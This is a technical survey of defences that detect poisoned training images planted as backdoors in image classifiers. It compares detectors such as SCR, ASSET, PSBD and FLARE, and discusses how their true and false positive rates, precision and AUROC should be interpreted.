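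Beatrix, which also relies on clean examples, tests whether features occur together in unusual combinations. It multiplies pairs of features and compares the products with those of clean images from the same class, so it can detect poison that leaves the average features unchanged. SAM-Beatrix first trains the network in a way that strengthens its response to the trigger. AGPD uses the directions of activation gradients, which describe how small changes in the features would alter the network's output. It screens classes first and then individual samples.

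### SCR: subtracting what clean images can explain

Yang and colleagues designed SCR to handle natural variation. They build a separate clean estimate for each image and study what is left over, instead of describing a class with one mean and one covariance.

1. Train a classifier on the suspect data. Take feature vectors from its last block of layers for every training image and for the trusted reference images, 30 per class.
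2. For each training image i, find the weighted average of the references with the same label that comes closest to it. The weights αᵢⱼ are at least 0, add up to 1, and minimise ‖hᵢ − Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ‖² + λ‖αᵢ‖². The second term discourages relying on very few references.
3. Subtract this average to get the residual: rᵢ = hᵢ − Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ.
4. In each class c, fit two Gaussian distributions to the residuals, one centred on zero and one on an unknown shift u_c: p(r) = (1 − π_c) N(r; 0, I) + π_c N(r; u_c, I). The fitting procedure estimates both the shift and the share π_c of images that have it.
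5. Measure each class's shift, U_c = ‖u_c‖/√d, where d is the number of features. Compute Z_c = (U_c − median)/MAD, where the MAD is the median distance of the classes from their median. Continue only with classes for which Z_c exceeds 10.
6. Score each image in those classes by the length of its residual along the shared direction: sᵢ = rᵢ · u_c/‖u_c‖.
7. Score the m references of the class in the same way, reconstructing each from the others. Flag a training image if its score exceeds the references' mean by more than t × (standard deviation) × √(1 + 1/m).

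The factor t comes from the Student-t distribution, at a level meant to flag 1% of clean images. With 30 references, the threshold is about 2.5 standard deviations above the references' mean.

A small example shows why SCR needs both the subtraction and the direction. Suppose a class has two references with features (0, 0) and (2, 0), and λ is 0. Two poisoned samples lie at (0.5, 3) and (1.5, 3). The closest averages of the references are (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 0), so both samples have the residual (0, 3), although their features differ. For an unusual clean image at (5, 0), the closest average is (2, 0), which leaves the residual (3, 0), as long as the other two. But along the poisoned samples' shared direction (0, 1), they score 3 and the clean image scores 0.

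SCR assumes that poison shifts the features in roughly the same direction each time, and that no average of clean images reproduces this shift. A BadNets patch should cause such a shift. WaNet's fixed warp should too, if the network responds to it consistently, because SCR compares the network's responses rather than pixels. WaNet's cover samples keep their true labels, so they occur in every class. Any shift they cause may therefore raise the median as well, in which case the target class would stand out because of its poison.

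The same comparison with the median limits the method to attacks on one or a few classes. If an attack shifted every class to a similar degree, every class might be too close to the median for the method to flag. Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work.

### What happens when SCR loses a part

Yang and colleagues replaced or removed the steps one at a time to find out which ones matter. The table gives the average TPR and FPR, in per cent, over all attacks on each dataset.

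| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCR | 99.71 / 1.96 | 99.87 / 0.43 | 99.81 / 0.23 |
| Subtract the mean of all references in the class | 90.51 / 0.58 | 77.48 / 0.01 | 44.44 / 0.04 |
| Subtract the nearest reference | 18.13 / 0.16 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Subtract the mean of the five nearest | 80.08 / 0.37 | 88.36 / 0.01 | 65.56 / 0.04 |
| No class screening | 99.81 / 47.07 | 99.87 / 56.22 | 99.81 / 63.03 |
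| Score by length of residual, ignoring direction | 70.23 / 0.72 | 15.97 / 0.02 | 25.48 / 0.03 |

Individual reconstruction matters most on datasets with many classes. Using a fixed class mean instead still finds nine tenths of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10 but less than half on Tiny ImageNet. SCR flags no images on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet when it uses only the nearest reference, probably because no class passes the screen.

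Without class screening, the FPR rises to between 47% and 63%, although the threshold is supposed to flag only 1% of clean images. Yang and colleagues explain that SCR fits the shared direction to the training images and then scores those same images along it. Even in a clean class, the fit finds some accidental pattern, and the training images score higher along it than the references, which were not used in the fit.

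Screening keeps this problem out of the clean classes but not the target class, which can lose many of its clean images even when the overall FPR is low. If the roughly 505 clean images that SCR flagged in the BadNets test all came from the target class, that class lost 10% of its 5,000 clean images, ten times the intended rate. For TaCT, an attack that works only on images from a chosen source class, the FPR of 5.94% means about 2,900 wrongly flagged images, which under the same assumption would be more than half of the target class.

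### Labels that the network learns too fast

Behaviour-based detection can start while the classifier is still training. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the average loss on clean and poisoned images. In all nine cases, the loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones during the first few epochs, or passes through the data. In six, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs.

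The obvious detector would stop early and flag the images with the lowest loss. Li and colleagues found this unreliable, because an average hides poisoned samples that the network learns slowly, and after about 20 epochs many clean images have a low loss too. They therefore changed the training so that clean images can't catch up. With ℓ as the loss on one image and γ = 0.5, the network minimises the average of

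sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

Training lowers an image's loss as usual while it is above 0.5, but flips the sign of the loss below 0.5, which pushes it back up. A loss of 0.5 means the network gives the image's label a probability of about 61%, so clean images tend to stay near that level of confidence. The loss on poisoned images falls so fast that it drops below 0.5 anyway. After 20 epochs, the method isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss.

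This list is much too short to clean a dataset. On CIFAR-10, it contains 500 images, so if 5,000 are poisoned, removing the listed images leaves at least 4,500 poisoned ones in the training set. Anti-Backdoor Learning uses the isolated images to make the network unlearn the backdoor during the remaining 80 epochs, so scoring the list by its TPR would be misleading.

The method needs no trusted images. It assumes that triggers are easy to learn, and Li and colleagues argue that attackers can't avoid this, since a trigger that is hard to learn would weaken the attack or require many more poisoned samples. BadNets fits this argument well, but Li and colleagues did not test WaNet, whose trigger may be harder to learn because its cover samples force the network to learn one specific warp.

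### Making clean and poisoned images behave differently

Other methods deliberately create a difference between clean and poisoned images. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes one called Confusion Training, which trains a network on the suspect data together with trusted images that carry random labels. The random labels contradict what the network learns from ordinary objects, so it fails to fit the clean images in the suspect data. But the trusted images contain no trigger, so their labels don't contradict the link between the trigger and the target class. The method therefore flags images as likely poisoned if the network still predicts their given labels.

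This method should detect both BadNets and WaNet, because neither a patch nor a warp depends on the object in the picture. The assumption fails when the trigger resembles the target class. Pan and colleagues found that Confusion Training missed Narcissus, a clean-label attack that optimises its trigger to push images towards that class. They also found that the method needs careful tuning for different poison rates. This might explain why, in Yang and colleagues' tests, Confusion Training found 96.8% of the WaNet poison on CIFAR-10 but none on CIFAR-100, a difference the assumption doesn't account for.

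Pan and colleagues' own detector, ASSET, alternates between two training steps with opposite effects. The first uses trusted images to make the network's class scores more equal. The second uses suspect images and, when they are labeled, increases the network's loss on them. Clean suspect images resemble the trusted ones, so the two steps roughly cancel out for them. Only the second step affects poisoned images, so they end up with a high loss.

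When poison is rare, the second step acts almost entirely on clean images and the difference disappears. So ASSET first trains another small network to pick out the most suspicious images in each batch, and applies the second step only to those. To set the final threshold, it discards the half of the dataset with the highest loss, fits a Gaussian distribution to the rest, and flags every image that is extremely unlikely under this distribution. This requires that no more than half of the dataset is poisoned.

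ASSET makes no assumption about the form of the trigger, so it should work equally well against BadNets and WaNet. However, WaNet's cover samples also look unlike the trusted images, so ASSET might flag them along with the poison. Gao and colleagues also criticise ASSET for a high false positive rate on datasets that contain no poison.

### Answers that survive a disturbance

Scaled prediction consistency multiplies an image's pixel values by several factors and counts how often the answer stays the same:

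SPC(x) = (number of factors n for which f(n · x) = f(x)) ÷ (number of factors)

The assumption is that the network relies so heavily on the trigger that it still predicts the target class after brightening has made the rest of the image unrecognizable. A black-and-white patch is an ideal case because brightening doesn't change it. The outcome is less certain for WaNet, whose trigger is a displacement of pixels. Brightening does not undo the displacement, but it turns many pixels white, which erases the edges where the displacement shows. MSPC, developed by Pal and colleagues, limits this loss by scaling only part of the image, and IBD-PSC amplifies the network's parameters instead of the pixels.

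PSBD also disturbs the network and leaves the image alone. It uses dropout, which sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero. Developers normally use dropout during training, but PSBD switches it on afterwards. Let c be the class that the network predicts without dropout, P_c(x) the probability it gives that class, and P_c⁽ⁱ⁾(x) the same probability in the i-th of k passes with dropout. The score is the loss of confidence:

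PSU(x) = P_c(x) − (1/k) Σᵢ P_c⁽ⁱ⁾(x)

The score is an image's initial value minus its average over the later passes, and a low score suggests that the image is poisoned. For example, a clean image that drops from 0.98 to 0.05, 0.20 and 0.11 in three passes scores 0.98 − 0.12 = 0.86. A poisoned image that goes from 0.99 to 0.97, 0.99 and 0.95 scores 0.99 − 0.97 = 0.02.

Li and colleagues first measured the variation between passes with dropout, but this was unreliable for WaNet, so they switched to measuring the loss of confidence, which worked for both BadNets and WaNet. At a suitable dropout rate, the predicted class changed in about 80% of passes for clean images and almost never for poisoned ones.

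In the networks with a BadNets or WaNet backdoor on CIFAR-10, almost all of the clean predictions moved to the target class. Li and colleagues call this neuron bias. In their explanation, once dropout has removed much of the evidence for the true class, the network predicts the class with the strongest connections, and the backdoor has strengthened those of the target class. Predictions for poisoned images don't change because they are already the target class. On Tiny ImageNet, most clean predictions moved to classes other than the target, so this explanation does not fully account for the effect.

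It also implies that clean images of the target class should keep their predicted class and so look like poison. In the BadNets test with 10% poison, PSBD wrongly flagged 10.4% of the clean images. This is close to the target class's share of the clean images, though the match could be a coincidence.

The defender needs trusted images, without labels, to choose two settings. The first is the dropout rate. Among the rates at which the predicted class changes in about 80% of passes for the trusted images, PSBD chooses the one at which the training set differs most from the trusted images. The second is the threshold, which is the 25th percentile of the trusted images' scores. If clean training images had the same scores as the trusted ones, PSBD would flag a quarter of them, or 12,500 images in an unpoisoned CIFAR-10. The defender accepts this loss in advance and cannot use the rule to establish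 that a dataset is clean.

### Are triggers easier to learn than ordinary features?

Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) argue in *FLARE* that many of these methods share a hidden assumption that the link between trigger and target class is easier to learn than the features of real objects. They say this of methods that look for fast-falling loss or resistance to disturbance, and think it also partly explains the success of feature-based methods.

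They tested the assumption on CIFAR-10 with three versions each of BadNets and WaNet. The all-to-one version has a single target class. In the all-to-all version, each triggered image gets the label of the next class, so an image of class 3 is labeled 4. The untargeted version gives each poisoned sample a random label. During the first ten epochs, the attack success rate of both all-to-one attacks quickly approached 100%. It rose more slowly than clean accuracy in the all-to-all versions and stayed near zero in the untargeted ones. Poisoned samples in the all-to-all and untargeted versions also lost their resistance to disturbance, and the model's confidence on them fell much as it did on clean images.

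The all-to-all result makes sense, because the network has to recognise the object before it can give the next label, so it can't rely on the trigger alone. But the experiment supports the assumption for BadNets and WaNet in their usual form. It also fills a gap in the evidence for Anti-Backdoor Learning by showing that the network learns an all-to-one WaNet backdoor quickly.

Gao and colleagues provide stronger counterexamples, because theirs have only one target class. When the backdoor worked only for images from one source class, the poisoned images often had a higher loss than clean ones. With Narcissus at a poison rate of 0.05% (25 images), the poisoned images had a higher loss throughout training, so a detector that flags the images with the lowest loss would select clean ones.

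Each team built a detector that does not rely on the assumption. FLARE, which needs no trusted images, collects features from all layers instead of one. From each feature map, the grid of values that one filter in the network produces, it keeps the least typical value. It compresses the results into a few dimensions and divides the dataset into two clusters according to how densely the images are packed. One cluster should contain the clean images of every class, so FLARE drops the last layers, where classes separate most, until the larger cluster stays intact. It then flags the cluster that stays intact over the wider range of densities, on the assumption that a shared trigger makes poisoned images cluster unusually tightly.

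BadNets and WaNet should both form such a cluster, but the published algorithm always flags one of its two clusters, even if the split is unrelated to poison. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that this happens. In many of the tests where FLARE found almost no poison, its FPR was close to 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet. Those are the shares of a single class in datasets with 10, 100 and 200 classes, so FLARE had probably separated one ordinary class from the rest.

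Gao and colleagues' detector, Telltale, also uses the loss as its signal but doesn't rely on poisoned images having a low loss. It records each image's loss in every epoch and discards the epochs before the network has mostly finished learning. In a 120-epoch run with BadNets, this left the epochs from the 93rd onwards. A small network compresses each remaining loss curve, and a Fourier transform turns it into a set of frequencies, so that images whose losses fluctuate similarly end up close together. Telltale then applies DBSCAN, a clustering method that doesn't need the number of clusters in advance and can return a single cluster when the data is clean. This approach relies on the losses of clean and poisoned images fluctuating differently once training has settled, which could hold for both BadNets and WaNet, whichever the network learns faster.

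### Trusted images

The detectors differ widely in what a defender must supply. The table shows how many trusted images each detector uses for CIFAR-10. Most of the figures are the numbers the developers used, and the figure for Confusion Training comes from Pan and colleagues.

| Detector | Trusted images | Further requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | none | an upper limit on the poisoned share |
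| Activation clustering | none | poison is the minority of its class |
| SPECTRE | sources disagree | the number of poisoned samples |
| SCR | 300, labelled | one class stands out from the others |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | none | the network learns poison faster |
| Confusion Training | at least 2,000, labelled | tuning for the poison rate |
| ASSET | 1,000, unlabelled | at most half of the data is poisoned |
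| PSBD | 2,500, unlabelled | an acceptable loss of clean images |
| FLARE | none | poison forms the more stable cluster |
| Telltale | none | losses fluctuate differently after training settles |

Yang and colleagues gave every method that uses clean images 30 per class. This equal budget favors SCR, because SCR's TPR levels off at that number, while Confusion Training and PSBD received less than a sixth of what they usually use. SCR also needs more clean images when there are more classes, with 3,000 required for CIFAR-100 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet.

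In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) instead use as trusted data a few training images that the defender has inspected and identified as clean or poisoned. On CIFAR-10, they use 20 clean images, two per class, and only two poisoned ones.

So few examples can't train a classifier, so SAGE fits nothing to them. It uses a network trained beforehand on CIFAR-100, which the attacker has not touched, to turn images into feature vectors. For each remaining training image i, it computes

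ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(i, j)) · gⱼ ÷ Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(i, j))

The sums run over the 22 verified images, with gⱼ equal to 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one. The function sim is the cosine similarity of two feature vectors, which lies between −1 and 1, and τ controls how much more weight the nearest examples get. SAGE removes the image if ĝᵢ is at least 0.5.

Because clean examples outnumber poisoned ones by ten to one, an image must be clearly more similar to the poisoned ones to be flagged. If it has one similarity to all the poisoned examples and another to all the clean ones, the gap between them must be at least ln(10)/τ. The appendix lists two learned values of τ for what appears to be the same configuration, about 13 and about 3.5. These require gaps of 0.18 and 0.65, and the second is very demanding.

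SAGE assumes that poisoned samples look similar even to a network that has never learned the trigger. Han and colleagues tested this assumption only on clean-label attacks, including four backdoor attacks. Standard BadNets and WaNet attacks could be difficult for SAGE to detect, because training on clean photographs doesn't teach a network to respond strongly to a small patch or a slight warp. To such a network, a patched truck might look more like a clean truck than like a patched horse.

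Finding the two poisoned examples may also take a lot of work. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of the poisoned samples whose labels were correct. At that miss rate and a poison rate of 1%, a defender inspecting images at random would have to look at more than 1,400, on average, to find two.

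## Scoring a detector: rates, thresholds and missed images

Yang and colleagues scored SCR and eight other detectors by TPR, the percentage of poisoned images flagged, and FPR, the percentage of clean images flagged. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, clean images far outnumber poisoned ones, so one percentage point of TPR is 5 images and one percentage point of FPR is 495. Converting the rates into image counts makes it easier to see how many poisoned images a detector missed and how many clean ones it discarded.

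### From rates to images

The conversion needs two formulas:

missed poison = (1 − TPR) × number of poisoned samples

discarded clean images = FPR × number of clean images

In the BadNets test, SCR missed 9 of the 500 poisoned samples and discarded about 505 of the 49,500 clean images. PSBD found all the poisoned samples but discarded about 5,600 clean images, an FPR of 11.31%. The table shows the same calculation for six of the nine detectors. Precision is the share of flagged images that are poisoned.

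| Detector | BadNets, 1%: missed of 500 | Clean discarded | Precision | WaNet, 5%: missed of 2,500 | Clean discarded | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 9 | 505 | 49% | 2 | 651 | 79% |
| PSBD | 0 | 5,598 | 8% | 26 | 10,778 | 19% |
| Confusion Training | 24 | 1,980 | 19% | 79 | 1,501 | 62% |
| SPECTRE | 26 | 25 | 95% | 1,159 | 1,159 | 54% |
| AGPD | 146 | about 0 | over 99% | 19 | 14 | 99% |
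| FLARE | 465 | 99 | 26% | 2,465 | 4,427 | 1% |

The same TPR can be good or bad depending on how many samples were poisoned. Pan and colleagues varied the poison rate of a BadNets attack and counted the poisoned samples each detector missed. Confusion Training missed 1 of 25 at the lowest rate and 16 of 10,000 at 20%. Its TPR rose from 96% to 99.8%, but it left sixteen times as many poisoned samples in the data. Pan and colleagues count a filter as failed if it leaves more than 30, because that many could still support a backdoor in their tests of BadNets and Blended. By that standard, Confusion Training fails on WaNet in the table above despite a TPR of 96.84%. The limit is probably too strict for WaNet, though, since 250 poisoned samples produced almost no backdoor in the tests described earlier.

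### How many flags are right

Precision depends on the poison rate p as well as on the detector:

precision = p · TPR ÷ (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR)

SCR's precision was higher on WaNet than on BadNets, even though its FPR was also higher, because the WaNet dataset contained five times as much poison. If SCR had the same true and false positive rates as on BadNets but only 0.1% of the images were poisoned, it would find 49 of 50 poisoned images and flag about 510 clean ones, for a precision of 9%. Precision figures from tests with different poison rates therefore aren't comparable.

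A defender who only deletes the flagged images can often tolerate low precision. SCR, for example, discarded 505 images, which is 1% of CIFAR-10. Low precision is a bigger problem for someone trying to trace poison back to its supplier, which Hou and colleagues give as one purpose of cleaning a dataset. About half of the images on SCR's BadNets list are clean and would be false leads.

Some papers combine precision and TPR in the F1 score, which is 2 × found ÷ (2 × found + missed + wrongly flagged). On BadNets, AGPD has a higher F1 score than SCR (0.83 against 0.66), although AGPD left 146 poisoned samples in the data and SCR left 9. The F1 score gives a missed poisoned sample the same weight as a discarded clean image, which few defenders would do.

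### A good ranking still needs a cut-off

Many detectors give each image a score, and the list of flagged images depends on where the defender sets the cut-off. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off because it measures only the ranking. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample has a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean image. Multiplying the number of clean images by (1 − AUROC) therefore gives the average number that rank above a poisoned sample. For CIFAR-10 at a 1% poison rate, an AUROC of 0.99 means that an average of 495 clean images rank above each poisoned sample, about as many as there are poisoned samples.

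Tamang gives an example from a set of 4,708 chest X-rays in two classes, 235 of them poisoned. Spectral Signatures had an AUROC of 0.941, which Tamang's software labelled "excellent". But the 235 highest-ranked images included only 73 of the poisoned ones (31.1%).

The cause seems to be how the software compares classes. It replaces each score with the image's rank within its own class, so the top 5% of the clean class ranks as high as the top 5% of the target class. Suppose the detector had ranked every poisoned image in the target class above every clean one. That class holds 1,449 of the X-rays, so it would supply about 72 of the top 235, all poisoned, and the clean class would supply the rest. The AUROC would be 0.941. Both numbers match the reported results, so the ranking within the target class was probably perfect, and the defender's problem was not knowing which class was the target.

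AUROC can also favour the wrong detector. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied FLIP, an attack that changes the labels of 1,500 CIFAR-10 images but not their pixels. The trigger appears only after training. In an attack on dogs with cat as the target class, they compared two ways of finding the wrong labels. Confident Learning uses a classifier's predicted probabilities, and the other method compares each image with the average features of each class.

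| Method | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.353 |
| Comparison with class averages | 0.951 | 0.727 |

AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against TPR. It depends heavily on the top of the ranking, which is the only part a defender removes, while AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of a poisoned and a clean image. When two methods each removed 2,728 images, the one with the higher AUROC left a much stronger attack after retraining. Ranking the methods by AUROC gave the wrong order for two of the four class pairs tested.

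A defender who has a ranking with a high AUPRC must still decide how many images to remove. If the poison rate is unknown, the top 500 images might be all of the poison or a tenth of it. Pal and colleagues list twelve earlier defences and judge that nine need a threshold set by hand or from the poison rate. According to *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), a fixed threshold on the training loss is inadequate because some clean images end up with losses as low as those of poisoned samples. The lowest losses do belong mostly to poisoned samples, so ranking images by loss can still supply a small set with a high share of poisoned images.

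Pal and colleagues built a cut-off at a score of zero into their detector, MSPC. With this cut-off, MSPC wrongly flagged between 10% and 16% of clean images on CIFAR-10, but at most 0.6% on two datasets with 200 classes each. A built-in cut-off can therefore give a very different false positive rate on new data.

Small changes to a setting can matter as much. FLARE uses a threshold to decide when a cluster of images is stable enough. Hou and colleagues found that raising it from 0.03 to 0.04 increased the FPR on the label-consistent attack from 0% to 33.89%, while the TPR stayed at 100%. Their default of 0.02 is safely below the jump in that test, but a defender with an unfamiliar dataset doesn't know which images are poisoned and so can't check where the jump occurs.

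Some scores are too coarse for a precise cut-off. One of Dey and Islam's methods counts how many of an image's 20 nearest neighbours have a different label, so only 21 scores are possible. In one attack, 396 images tied for the most suspicious score. If a defender had wanted to remove only 200, the choice would have depended on their order in the file.

### When the test supplies part of the answer

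Yang and colleagues' test of SPECTRE was semi-oracle, meaning that it gave the detector information a real defender would lack. They supplied the target class and the number of poisoned samples. This is a fair way to see how well SPECTRE ranks images within a class, but it changes the meaning of both rates.

SPECTRE's results are consistent with flagging exactly as many images as there are poisoned samples. Each missed poisoned sample then means one false alarm, which is why SPECTRE has 1,159 of each on WaNet. This rule also limits the FPR. In a dataset with 500 poisoned samples and 49,500 clean images, a detector that flagged 500 images, all wrongly, would have an FPR of 500 ÷ 49,500 = 1.01%, slightly lower than SCR's on BadNets. SPECTRE's low FPR is therefore no evidence that it would flag few clean images if it had to set its own threshold.

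The rule also suggests a misprint in SPECTRE's FPR against COMBAT, a clean-label attack. The table gives a TPR of 37.52% and an FPR of 32.90%. Missing 1,562 of 2,500 poisoned samples should produce 1,562 false alarms, or 3.29% of the clean images, so the decimal point is probably in the wrong place. Correcting it would lower SPECTRE's average FPR on CIFAR-10 from 3.09% to 0.62%.

Dey and Islam measured how much it helps to know the target class. In the dog-to-cat attack, almost all the poisoned images were in the cat class.

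| How SPECTRE chose the images | Images removed | Poison found |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores in the whole dataset | 2,728 | 23.3% |
| Highest scores in the target class | 2,728 | 80.5% |
| Highest-scoring half of every class | about 25,000 | 84.9% |

SPECTRE scores each class on its own scale, so its scores were not meant to rank the whole dataset at once. The realistic alternative is to remove the same share of every class, which here removed about 23,700 clean images. When the target class was known, SPECTRE found 82.8% of the poisoned images while removing 1,739 clean ones.

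An evaluation can include such help without highlighting it. In Pan and colleagues' main comparison, the TPR and FPR for Spectral Signatures imply that it removed 1.5 times the true number of poisoned samples in every attack: 3,750 images when 2,500 were poisoned, and 750 when 500 were. These counts follow from the method's standard rule with the exact poison rate as its upper limit, which a real defender would have to guess.

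### What an average leaves out

Yang and colleagues weight every attack equally in their averages. On CIFAR-10, Confusion Training had an average TPR of 80.27%, but it found none of the poison from two of the twelve attacks, BPP and Adap-Blend, and averaged 96.3% on the other ten. Beatrix had a similar overall average, 81.17%, and never fell below 40.8%. An attacker who knew the detector could evade Confusion Training by choosing BPP or Adap-Blend, but Beatrix would still catch a substantial part of the poison from any of the twelve attacks.

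SCAn's averages are harder to interpret because it failed to identify the poisoned class on seven of the twelve attacks, for which the table shows dashes instead of rates. The average TPR of 39.99% counts those seven attacks as zeros. The average FPR is 0.00%, so it can't include any clean images that SCAn flagged in a wrong class.

Pan and colleagues report the worst result as well as the average, though a worst result covers only the attacks tested. In their tests, Confusion Training averaged 83.5% with a worst case of 0%, and their own detector, ASSET, averaged 95.8% with a worst case of 90.7%. SCR would also do well by this measure. Its lowest TPR across the thirty attack settings on the three datasets was 98.2%, on the BadNets test that opened this section.

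### Are cover samples clean?

Cover samples fit neither group well, because the attacker planted them but their labels are correct. The WaNet test had 5,000 of them.

Yang and colleagues must have counted the 5,000 cover samples as clean when they calculated false-alarm rates. Their table lists a rate of 2.44% for SPECTRE, which had 1,159 false alarms. That is the rate for 47,500 clean images, a total that includes the cover samples. Without them, the total would be 42,500 and the rate 2.73%. The same calculation for WaNet on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet leads to the same conclusion.

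This is defensible because the aim is to find the samples that teach the backdoor, and cover samples don't teach it. Removing only the cover samples could even help the attacker, because in Adap-Blend they are triggered images with correct labels, which weaken the link between trigger and target class. But a defender investigating a supplier would want to find cover samples, and a detector that flags them has detected real tampering.

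Counting cover samples as clean can change a detector's FPR considerably. When Hou and colleagues switched off one part of FLARE to test its effect, the FPR rose from 0.00% to 20.15%. They designed that part for attacks such as WaNet, and their standard setting has 10% poisoned samples and 20% cover samples. In that setting, an FPR of 20.15% would be about 9,070 images, close to the 10,000 cover samples in the dataset. If most of the flagged images were cover samples, the weakened FLARE had found nearly everything the attacker planted, but the FPR makes it look as if FLARE had discarded a fifth of the ordinary images.

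Cover samples can't explain all of SCR's false alarms. Its two highest FPRs on CIFAR-10 are for TaCT and Adap-Blend, which both use cover samples. With Adap-Blend, SCR flagged about 1,770 images that were not poisoned. The dataset contained only 500 cover samples, so at least about 1,270 of those images were ordinary. Reporting a separate flag rate for cover samples would make such estimates unnecessary.

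### FLARE in two papers

FLARE was nearly perfect in tests by Hou and colleagues but failed on several of the same attacks in tests by Yang and colleagues. Both teams used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18. The table gives TPR and FPR in per cent, with Yang and colleagues' poison rates in brackets. Hou and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data in every test.

| Attack | Hou and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
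|---|---|---|
| Blended | 100.00 / 0.02 | 97.80 / 0.00 (1%) |
| Label-consistent | 100.00 / 0.00 | 100.00 / 0.00 (1%) |
| BadNets | 100.00 / 0.00 | 7.00 / 0.20 (1%) |
| WaNet | 98.14 / 0.00 | 1.40 / 9.32 (5%) |
| SSBA | 99.98 / 0.01 | 0.88 / 49.66 (5%) |

The lower poison rates can explain only part of the gap. Hou and colleagues also tried rates from 2% to 10% on BadNets, SSBA and the label-consistent attack, and the TPR stayed close to 100%. The 1% rate is below that range, so it might account for the BadNets result, but SSBA's 5% rate is within the range and can't by itself account for the SSBA result. FLARE also found all the BadNets poison at 1% on Tiny ImageNet in Yang and colleagues' own tests.

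FLARE's design makes sudden failure likely, because it misses almost all the poisoned images if it splits the data into clusters incorrectly or chooses the wrong cluster. With SSBA, it flagged about 23,600 clean images and only 22 poisoned ones. The FPR jumps between thresholds of 0.03 and 0.04, so a small change can be enough to spoil the result.

Bad luck in a few training runs is a less likely explanation, because Yang and colleagues report little variation over their ten runs. A consistent difference between the set-ups, such as in the exact trigger, the victim model's training or FLARE's settings, is more plausible. Running both versions of FLARE on the same poisoned images and the same trained network would show whether the results differ because of the detector or its inputs.

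The results also differ in the other direction. Confusion Training found none of the label-consistent poison in Hou and colleagues' test and all of it in Yang and colleagues'. The poison rate is a good explanation here, because a clean-label attack that poisons 10% of CIFAR-10 has to poison every training image in the target class. The victim model's clean accuracy was only 84.2%, compared with at least 92.5% for the other attacks with a single target class, as expected if the model had stopped recognising ordinary images of one of the ten classes. At a 1% poison rate, only a tenth of the target class is poisoned, so the detection task is different.

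Reported scores also differ between papers for detectors other than FLARE. Pan and colleagues report a TPR of 0.64% for Spectral Signatures on WaNet, while Lin and colleagues report 59.6%. A detector's score applies to the particular set of poisoned images and victim model used in the test, so a table that copies scores from different papers can rank detectors incorrectly.

### False alarms on unpoisoned data

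Hou and colleagues ran six detectors on datasets that contained no poison. The counts below are calculated from the detectors' false positive rates. SCALE-UP is the brightening method that MSPC was developed from.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: flagged of 50,000 | Tiny ImageNet: flagged of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 3,655 | 490 |
| SCALE-UP | 15,720 | 4,620 |
| MSPC | 225 | 610 |
| IBD-PSC | 655 | 50 |
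| Confusion Training | 3,950 | 18,650 |
| FLARE | 5 | 2,890 |

A detector's false positive rate (FPR) on poisoned data doesn't predict how many images it will wrongly flag when the data is clean, as it is for many defenders. MSPC flagged 13.14% of the clean images in the BadNets-poisoned dataset but 0.45% of the images in unpoisoned CIFAR-10. FLARE's FPR was 0.00% in almost every poisoned Tiny ImageNet test, but it discarded 2,890 images from the unpoisoned version.

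Most of the usual scores don't work when the training set contains no poisoned images. Tamang points out that AUROC is undefined, since there are no poisoned images to rank, and that precision is zero if the detector flags anything and undefined if it flags nothing. Precision averaged over several runs would therefore leave out the runs in which the detector correctly flagged nothing. The number of images flagged in each run and the share of runs with any flags are more informative.

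SCR flagged nothing on the unpoisoned versions of its three datasets, which is the best possible result. This matters more for SCR than for most detectors, because if its screening wrongly selected a clean class, that class could lose about half of its images.

But three datasets are a small sample. A detector that raised a false alarm on 63% of clean datasets would still pass three independent tests in a row about 5% of the time. Repeated training on the same three datasets would test the effect of random variation in training, but it wouldn't show how SCR behaves on data with mislabelled images, near-duplicates or a class made up of two very different kinds of object. Testing SCR on such data and reporting the highest class score beside the cut-off of 10 would show how close it comes to a false alarm.

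## Filtering, retraining and measuring the attack again

Flagging or deleting images doesn't remove a backdoor from a classifier that has already trained on them, because the backdoor is in the classifier's parameters. Li and colleagues write in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* that detection can reveal a risk, but the defender still has to purify the model. With a dataset-level detector, the defender usually deletes the flagged images and trains a new classifier on the rest, starting from random parameter values.

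### The two-step protocol

In their 2019 benchmark, Xiang and colleagues recorded each detector's TPR and FPR. They then deleted the flagged images, retrained, and measured the new classifier's ASR and clean accuracy. They did this for Spectral Signatures, activation clustering and their own detector, cluster impurity, which divides each class's images into clusters and blurs each image slightly. If blurring changes many of the classifier's predictions in a cluster, the detector removes that cluster. Blurring should destroy a single-pixel trigger, so the classifier should assign poisoned images to their original class, while its predictions for clean images should mostly stay the same.

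The main attack used 1,000 poisoned samples and six strengths of pixel change. The ranges below cover all six.

| Detector | TPR | Poison left, of 1,000 | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster impurity | 96–99% | 11–38 | negligible ASR, clean accuracy unchanged |
| Activation clustering | 62–85% | 149–378 | fairly successful, but poor against faint triggers |
| Spectral Signatures | 44–67% | 334–557 | attack survives, clean accuracy falls |

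Xiang and colleagues made the test easier for activation clustering by applying it only to the poisoned class and always removing the cluster with more poisoned images.

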